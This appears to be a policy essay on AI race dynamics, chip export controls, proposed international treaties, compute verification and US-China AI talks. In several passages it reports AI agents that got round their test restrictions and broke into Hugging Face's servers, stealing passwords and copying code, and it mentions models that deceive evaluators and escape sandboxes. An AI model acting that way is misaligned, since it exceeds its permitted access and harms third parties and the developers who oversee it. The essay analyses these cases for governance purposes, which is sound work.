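Export controls can't give Anthropic a longer lead over OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. While Anthropic waits, its American competitors can catch up or get further ahead.

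In the race model, a leader with several rivals has to keep its safety level within Δ / *e* for each one, so the rival with the lowest figure sets the limit. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one. Enmity is 0.2 for the American rival, which would be sorry to lose but wouldn't think it a catastrophe, and 1 for the Chinese rival. The American rival allows a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese rival 0.4, so the Chinese company sets the limit. A chip control that widened the gap with China from 0.4 to 0.6 would let the leader raise its safety level only to 0.5, because the American rival would then set the limit. If the American rival's enmity were 0.5 instead, it would set the limit at 0.2 from the start, and the chip control would not raise it.

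The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement in July called *Pacing the Frontier*. It summarises them as arguing that no company or country can slow things down alone. Fortune adds that they want tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will require government support.

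A lead over China could still improve safety indirectly. Politicians who oppose regulation often say that it would let China catch up. InfoCom reports that President Trump has made this argument for lighter rules. If the United States were two years ahead, the argument would be much weaker, and Congress might be more willing to pass a law that slowed every American company at once. This is a better reason to expect chip controls to improve safety than the idea that companies will slow down voluntarily.

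So far, though, a lead of several months has not produced such a law. Perhaps the lead is too short, but people can argue against letting China catch up no matter how long the lead is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and reduced regulation. Someone who uses the race to justify both tighter chip controls and weaker safety rules is not offering to accept stricter safety rules in return for the chip controls.

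### How much caution the lead can pay for

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they make part of their progress by following American companies. If so, each month of American caution would shorten the lead by less than the full month that the basic argument assumes. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on similar specialised data, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that they are about six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow.

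Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *d* be the share of the follower's progress that would disappear if the leader stood still. The leader could then stop for about

*L* / (1 − *d*) months

before the follower drew level. With a lead of 6.5 months and *d* = 0, that is 6.5 months. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader, it is 13. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, and the formula is too generous for short pauses, since a follower can go on learning for some time from models and papers that are already out. As the follower closed in, it would also have less left to copy.

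How the leader slows down matters too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept up their research but held new models back longer for testing, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might grow. But this would still leave a risk of loss of control, because the most dangerous models would exist inside the companies, as the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in did.

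If ChinaTalk is right, the United States already has enough of a lead to be more cautious than it has been. That weakens the claim that new chip controls must come before any slowdown. The existing controls still matter, because ChinaTalk's estimate of how cautious the United States can be depends partly on China's shortage of chips.

### Keeping the lead

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the same view, on which the purpose of having a lead is to stay ahead.

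A country has serious reasons to keep its lead rather than spend it on safety. Rivals may be closer than tests suggest, and a country that gives up part of its lead can't be sure of getting it back. If AI speeds up AI research, small differences could also grow. If a gap tends to widen by 5% a month, for example, giving up six weeks today would reduce the lead a year from now by about 2.5 months. Amodei relied on the same compounding in January 2025, when he hoped to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. It also means that slowing down for safety would sacrifice much more of the future lead just when recursive self-improvement begins.

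But Hendrycks and his co-authors think self-improvement is also where people are most likely to lose control of AI. A lead in systems that nobody controls is worth very little. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he questions why advocates of the race assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Whether to keep the lead or use it for safety therefore depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely has good reason to side with Trump. Someone who puts it at 10% has less reason to keep the lead, because the race may end badly for the winner too.

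### The race itself and who sets its pace

Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In the race model, the question is how *e* would change. Chinese leaders who expect a permanent defeat may accept risks that they would refuse if second place were tolerable. China's commerce ministry has already treated Amodei's essay as evidence that the United States wants technological hegemony. It is unclear how much language like Amodei's affects Chinese developers, who had strong commercial reasons to move fast before he wrote the essay.

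The writer Zvi Mowshowitz instead criticises Anthropic's own part in the race. Anthropic hopes to set an example that other developers follow, though Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety improvements justify the added acceleration. He still supports the three chip bills that Amodei backs, based on what he knows of them, and thinks the American lead is already big enough for reasonable precautions.

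Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies decide how much of the lead to spend on safety. He believes that Amodei is sincere but expects his proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, earning a fifth of what the staff around her earn, will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would look less like modern bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed.

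The policy change in February supports Karpf, because Anthropic dropped a promise when keeping it might have become expensive. By November, Amodei had moved towards Karpf's position, writing in an essay that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants regulators to be able to block training as well as releases. Critics doubt that the company's lobbying matches the essay. Diario TI quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that the lobbying aims at minimal oversight. It also mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, which came to light in October, that would have overridden state laws.

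### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from a change in the lead unrelated to a safety scare. November's limits on renting American chips abroad may cause one. Diario TI reports that Nvidia has already suspended shipments to Southeast Asia because of the new rules. If Chinese developers fall further behind over the next year or two, and American developers then test for longer or accept binding limits, the argument that a lead improves safety will look much stronger. It will look weaker if American developers use the time to release more products. A new incident at one of the companies would make either result hard to interpret.

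Researchers could also look at why developers end pauses in training. A developer that resumes because its safeguards have passed an outside test has used its lead as Amodei hopes. If it resumes because a competitor has released a better model, its lead was too small, and researchers could tell from the competitor's nationality whether chip controls could have helped. Companies rarely publish their reasons in enough detail for researchers to distinguish these cases. Evaluators embedded in a company might learn the reasons, but they could report them only if their contracts allowed it.

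The effect on China is easier to observe. If Chinese progress slows a few months after American companies hold back their models, then the lead allows more caution than its length in months suggests. If Chinese progress speeds up, people who want to keep the lead will have a stronger argument. Anthropic's delay will be a small early test, although six weeks at one company may have too little effect to measure.

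The length of Anthropic's own announced waiting period may also help show whether a lead is spent on safety. Amodei says that the 14-day wait is an experiment and may grow longer. Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls so that companies have time to be careful, and it now has some of them. If the lead over China grows and the wait stays at 14 days, competition with China was probably not what kept it short.

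## Proposals for rules that bind developers in every country

A lead over rivals gives a developer time to be careful but doesn't oblige it to use that time. Several proposals would oblige developers in every country to be careful, through measures ranging from shared safety standards to threats of sabotage.

| | Common standards | Secure Chips Agreement | Cap on training | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
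| Whom it binds | Developers, through each country's law | States that want imported chips, and their developers | Member states; others lose access to chips | Any state that seeks dominance through AI |
| Main rule | Test models and report incidents | Accept inspected safety rules | No training above 10²⁴ operations | No project that rivals find intolerable |
| How others find a breach | Reports, audits, whistleblowers | Agency checks, chip registry | Inspectors, intelligence services | Espionage |
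| What follows | National penalties | No more chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage, then force |
| Part of export controls | None needed | Reward for compliance | One article of the treaty | Keep chips from terrorists and pariah states |

### Shared standards and incident reports

Under the mildest design, countries agree on how developers must test their models, guard the weights and report accidents, and each country writes those rules into its own law. The rules don't limit how capable a model may become. Belfield describes how such standards could come from cooperation between government testing bodies like UK AISI. If several of these bodies agree on the best way to test for a particular danger, and their governments then require that test, the countries have a common standard without a treaty. Regulators could later ask for notice before a large training run, then for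 a written case that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a developer might need permission to start the run and to release the model.

The first checks could be simple, such as an auditor comparing what a company promised in its published safety policy with what it did. Sixteen companies agreed at the 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Governments could make similar promises to one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches some early such promises. The United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

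The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates what incident reporting could add. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was under way, but its staff had found the agents' message board two weeks earlier. If the law had required a report whenever agents got round their test restrictions, even without doing harm, an outsider with no stake in finishing the test would have heard about it in June.

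This design doesn't need export controls, though a government could make good conduct a condition of a chip licence. Barnett notes that rules based on liability or company reports depend less on closely monitoring every training run, but he thinks they provide much less assurance.

A developer can meet every standard and still lose control of a system if the required tests miss the fault. The MIRI draft objects to relying on regulation at all, on the grounds that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI. A standard can't require developers to use an alignment method that doesn't exist, though it can require them to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

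Common standards also give governments little power over a country that ignores them. Governments can complain, but to do more they need something they can withhold from that country.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would develop safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of a supporting Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that failed the agency's checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar rule for nuclear material, which members may export only under IAEA safeguards.

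This would change the purpose of export controls. Current American rules restrict China's access to chips no matter how carefully Chinese developers behave. Under the agreement, a state could gain access by requiring its developers to follow the rules and accept inspections, and would lose access if it let them break the rules.

The leverage comes from how few companies make the chips. According to Belfield, each of the nuclear industry's controlled dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A useful chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state that broke the rules could not stay competitive for long on its stockpile.

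The point about stockpiles is a stronger argument about competition than about safety. A state that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, and better methods let it train more capable models on them each year. It could fall far behind the leaders and still build a system it can't control.

The threat also doesn't work on developers in the countries that supply the chips, because only domestic law can bind them. For these developers, Belfield relies on his rule that ties large accumulations of chips to safety oversight. He wrote in September 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and looked like a first step towards such a rule. The order that replaced it relies on voluntary oversight.

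The other difficulty is that China may not join. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because China is angry about the existing controls and the allies fear espionage. He adds that his agreement would at least offer China a way out of those controls. But when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged its developers from buying it. If China would rather build its own chips than accept American ones, the offer of chips will give it little reason to join.

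A chip agreement would also raise a question of fairness, because the supplying countries would in effect decide who may build frontier AI. Critics of the NPT similarly complain that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Belfield expects resentment from large buyers of chips such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The supplying countries may also take a long time to set up inspections. The IAEA took well over a decade after its founding to agree its model inspection rules, which it did in the early 1970s.

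### A cap on training

The MIRI draft is for people who think that even a careful developer, under inspection, shouldn't build much more capable systems yet. It sets limits on the number of operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit all its code and data beforehand and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written permission.
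- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ operations is illegal.

A large training run today takes about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴, would also have exceeded it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

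The draft also requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to go into a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to find and register these clusters. The number 16 follows from the training limits. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them take

10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds

or about a week, to reach the lower limit. The upper one takes them about two years. A hobbyist with a permitted cluster could therefore break the reporting rule, but would need great patience to break the ban.

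This system includes export controls. Members could normally sell chips to each other, with the technical body tracking every sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, even between members, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the treaty. An Executive Council would have to agree to each transfer. Its only members at first would be the United States, the main country imposing chip controls today, and China, the main target of those controls.

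A state suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, the Council could call for sanctions or make the state give up hardware. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

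A fixed compute limit grows weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run will be able to match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs after a little over four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the highest published estimate, that will take about 13 months. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and training across scattered clusters.

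To enforce that ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a number governments could plausibly track. However, a few people with ordinary computers might discover an entirely different way to build AI. Interviews will also achieve less as AI systems do more of the research.

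The draft acknowledges that a halt would have major drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would surrender its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The draft proposes that the halt last as long as necessary, possibly for decades, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. Someone who accepts that figure may well agree, but someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would be giving up a great deal for a small reduction in risk.

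Another concern is the power the treaty would give two governments, which would decide which AI research is legal and could question the people who do it. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control it. That prospect is frightening but uncertain, while governments would have the new powers as soon as the treaty took effect. The draft suggests safeguards such as narrow legal authority and openness, which would have to work in China as well as in the United States.

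### Finding the chips and checking their use

Neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on the other's word, so each would need a way to verify that the other is keeping to a cap on training. The first step is to find the chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

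Sales records help with smaller clusters, since manufacturers and dealers know who bought most of the chips, but they don't show where smuggled chips went. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These are probably scattered, but 100,000 of them in one data centre could complete a 10²⁶ training run in about 12 days at the speed assumed above.

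A chip's response time could also help prove its location. In a method that Belfield describes, a trusted server sends a chip a coded request and times the response. Nothing travels faster than light, so a correct response within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A slow response proves less, because the network may be busy. When MIRI published its draft in late 2025, existing chips didn't have the software for this, and their owners could have refused to install it.

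Inspectors must then tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training requires constant heavy traffic between all the chips, whereas running a finished model doesn't, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between groups of chips. The data centre could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run unless its operator had learned to train over slow connections. The draft therefore bans research on training that way.

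Another method is for operators to declare every job and for inspectors to rerun a random sample. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, rerunning 300 of them will expose at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips that the inspectors know about, and only if a rerun reliably gives the same result. Reinforcement learning makes checking harder, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Finding out what people are doing with a finished model is harder still. AI companies already look for users who seem to be making weapons, but nobody knows how much such monitoring misses.

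The third job is inspecting suspicious sites. Under the draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each of these inspections unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two powers' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would get legal protection and asylum. Military data centres would be a particular problem because, Barnett warns, a state may refuse to open them even if it has nothing to hide, and its rivals would have no way of knowing whether it does.

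States have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. The draft cites many such precedents, but says they show only that governments can agree to these measures, not that the measures would work for AI. One difference is that inspectors can count missiles but can't be sure they have found every copy of a model.

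Satellites, sales records, power measurements and human inspectors are available today, but reliable checks built into the chips are still being researched. The draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that it would take two to five years to develop checks that could withstand tampering by a capable state that feared getting caught. More than a year after that estimate, the draft reported no known significant progress. In August 2026, Barnett was still calling for the technology to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Until it does, the surest method is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which gives up all the benefits of using them.

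Cheating is more likely to succeed if it requires fewer chips. If a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips, other states will probably notice. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same run will take about 1,100 chips two years later, and other states may not notice it. The research ban therefore helps verification by slowing these efficiency gains, although compliance with the ban is much harder to verify than the location of a data centre.

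### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Militaries want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Instead of a moratorium, they rely on threats. A state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before completion, whether they think it will succeed or escape its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the great powers.

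The threats escalate in stages. A state might begin by spying on a developer's messages and devices, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply come next, followed by physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. Defence would be difficult. An insider could sabotage even a giant data centre built deep underground, which Hendrycks and colleagues estimate would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

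Chip controls matter in this design only because terrorists and pariah states might not respond rationally to threats. Deterrence doesn't require slowing China down.

Deterrence has the great advantage of needing no treaty, but it could start a conflict by mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of large AI projects are dangerous, and that spies identify 90% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of the flagged projects would then be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged project would usually be attacking a harmless one.

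Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this useful because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also means that a developer whose run has failed could blame a rival that did nothing.

Misaligned systems would add to the confusion. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese developer's servers in July, Beijing would have seen an American AI stealing passwords and copying private code, which are the kinds of acts on the lower rungs of the ladder. OpenAI could not have explained the break-in at first, because it didn't yet know the agents were its own.

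Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from one that only serves customers. Inspections would considerably reduce the risk of mistakes, but they would need much of the verification technology that a treaty needs, so deterrence avoids less of the hard work than it first appears to.

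It is also unclear when a state should act. A secret government project to build superintelligence would be a fairly clear target, but recursive self-improvement may happen gradually, at several companies that also sell chatbots, with no clear point at which a rival should attack. Smaller failures would probably never provoke an attack, so deterrence gives an ordinary developer little reason to fix a model that cheats.

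### Changes that governments could not undo

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, if they decided they had to. He identifies 15 changes and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. The restraints he has in mind resemble those in the MIRI draft, which he helped to write, so his answers matter most to people who might want such limits.

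| Reversibility | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new ways of building or running AI make training limits ineffective; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights become public or leak; an AI system that can survive without human help gets loose |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; developers learn to train across scattered clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the world divides into more powers, or the United States and China go to war |
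| Reversible | Operators learn to fool the chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments are unwilling to enforce the rules |

Barnett would work on chips first, even while a treaty has little support, because losing track of them is hard to undo, while most of the reversible changes are political. He wants governments to track existing chips and use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip production in a few places. He also wants them to fund research on monitoring and require developers to report their models' capabilities. These measures would not stop anyone from building AI now.

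The cap on training depends on such measures because nobody can enforce a limit on chips they can't find. The Secure Chips Agreement also depends on them, because access to chips is a reward only while no one else can supply them. Common standards could work without such measures. People who dislike today's export controls as a weapon against China could therefore still want some chip controls to prepare for an agreement with China.

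But they would want different controls from the present ones. Under an agreement, governments would need to know where the chips are, while the American rules are meant mainly to keep them out of Chinese hands. These goals can conflict. Barnett would like small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors can find the chips. In November, the United States restricted large rentals to Chinese companies. The rule improves record-keeping, but it also gives those companies more reason to use smuggled chips, which nobody can track, or Chinese ones, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Controls on chipmaking equipment have a similar problem if they speed up China's efforts to build its own.

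Barnett admits that nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, and argues that governments should therefore act early. This argument applies equally well in any year, so it doesn't show how much they should give up. It is convincing for a chip registry, which would require little sacrifice and have other uses, but much weaker for a ban on research, which would require great sacrifice from the first day.

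One of the irreversible changes may already be under way. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, even if it is harmless itself. The MIRI draft would limit training but let people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. If the best models of late 2026 can, a cap on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models.

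## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept common rules

Most of these designs need the United States and China to agree, and the two governments' first attempt to discuss runaway AI went badly. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed keen on an emergency channel for AI when they met the Americans near San Francisco in 2023, and both sides authorised talks, which opened in Geneva the next year. Four people who were at the talks told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about loss of control as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

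Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion because Washington had been restricting Chinese companies' supply of chips since 2022, and a limit on dangerous AI would have affected the same companies. The paper names only American participants and officials, and a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently.

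In Peru that November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". It was an easy promise because it didn't require either country to build weaker AI or admit inspectors. The agreement doesn't cover a developer losing control of a model. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

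### How Beijing describes the danger

Chinese officials now discuss loss of control much more openly than they did in Geneva. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Xi named loss of control as a risk in a July 2026 speech and that Beijing is watching incidents like the Hugging Face break-in very closely. In September, the week before Xi's state visit, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

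China's ruling party tolerates no rival, so it has strong reason to fear an AI system it can't switch off. But that fear could lead it to tighten control of Chinese companies and leave foreign ones alone. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind.

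It is unclear from Xi's words whether Beijing would accept common rules. He told Trump at the White House on 24 September that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to prevent misuse together and to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". "Human control" could mean preventing a model from escaping its developer, a weapon from firing without an order, or a chatbot from straying from the official line.

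The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, is far more specific. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it explicitly covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and break out of test environments. Under the framework, developers should also check safety during training. All of these items would be familiar to American researchers who worry about misalignment, but the framework is guidance and does not give outside evaluators a legal right to ongoing access to a developer's training process.

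China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some must pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators may inspect their training data and algorithms. American federal law provides no such powers. However, China's rules could easily fail to cover a model that isn't offered to the public, like the main model in the July break-in, which OpenAI never planned to release. Zhao adds that simply publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service.

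Officials have begun to address AI agents too. On 1 September, six days after the detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in appeared, the cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (the closed environments developers use for testing). The standards committee issued a voluntary guide to using agents safely in July, and in September it opened a consultation on a second voluntary guide, for people who build them.

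Many Americans doubt that Beijing is being frank about its aims. Chinese diplomats argue that their companies concentrate on using AI in factories and services, so the United States is driving the most dangerous research. If that is true, China would give up little by accepting a limit on the most capable systems. Remler doesn't believe this account and says China is behind because its leading developers lack compute, which several of them have complained about in public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a suspicion in Washington that the talk of applications might hide a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere".

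### How Washington describes it

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he called growing concern about its dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection anyone needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the day he received Xi, he wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

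Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, runs the talks with China and sounds more worried. In June, he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By 10 November, he was telling an audience in New York that a new dialogue with Beijing would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

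Trump's and Bessent's positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can want a telephone line for accidents and still refuse to limit what its companies build. Bessent is not reported to have proposed any such limit. Top officials also doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, and the president's team is divided over whether to negotiate at all. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) assessed policymakers' views and found almost no support for formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

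Some people asking for a slowdown partly share that view. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September, "You cannot do safety from second place."

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

| Meeting | What they agreed | Form | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To begin talks on AI safety | Announcement with few details | Agenda and dates |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Matching texts from both governments | Which incidents count, and what to report |
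| Shenzhen, November | People stay involved in major military decisions | Spoken understanding | What is "major", and how anyone would check |

The May agreement produced little at first. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that the governments had announced few details. By mid-September, they had not held the meeting they had planned to hold before Xi's visit.

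Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, then held a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Both governments published the result a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are almost identical. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still use AI. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

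Neither text requires a developer to test a model or a government to report an accident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

The setting of the talks may matter more than the wording. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes China's commerce ministry as placing the dialogue under the existing trade talks, with He and Bessent in charge. In Geneva, the Americans were dismayed when the discussion moved from runaway AI to export controls. Because the same two officials now handle both AI safety and trade, the two governments can more easily exchange a concession on one for progress on the other, or suspend the safety talks in a quarrel over tariffs.

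Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to comments Bessent made to CNBC the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi calling on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention the military. Bessent had said he expected the exchange of testing methods, which is weaker than saying the two countries had committed to it.

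The military understanding, if both armies follow it, would make an accidental war less likely. It limits what commanders hand over to AI, so it also offers some protection against people losing control by delegating too much. It would not address the risk of a model escaping a company's test environment.

The incident channel comes closest to addressing that danger, but a government can only share incidents it knows about. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so US officials could not have warned Beijing any sooner. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their developers report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects the channel to need technical staff.

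Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough to trigger a warning. Chan has in mind serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but also causes more false alarms and embarrassment, so governments that dislike embarrassment will be tempted to set it high.

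Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents from deliberate attacks, but the two can look the same to the country that is hit. Washington or Beijing could use the channel between them to pass off an attack as an accident, or could report a real accident and not be believed. The channel will be most useful if both sides have already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports to be true.

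### Why a shared danger may not be enough

Two governments can race even if both fear a disaster and would prefer that everyone be careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country that slows down cuts the chance of a global disaster by 3 percentage points, and that each government considers falling behind its rival as bad as a 5-point rise in that chance. Neither will slow down alone, because falling behind would outweigh the gain in safety. If both slow down together, the chance falls by 6 points and neither falls behind.

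The trouble is that cheating pays even better. A country that secretly carries on while the other slows down gets 3 points of safety for nothing and 5 for pulling ahead, a total of 8. If the other side catches it at once and the agreement collapses, both are back where they started, with a gain of zero. With a probability *q* of getting caught, cheating is worth 8(1 − *q*), and honesty is worth 6. An honest agreement is therefore stable only if

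8(1 − *q*) < 6, or *q* > 25%

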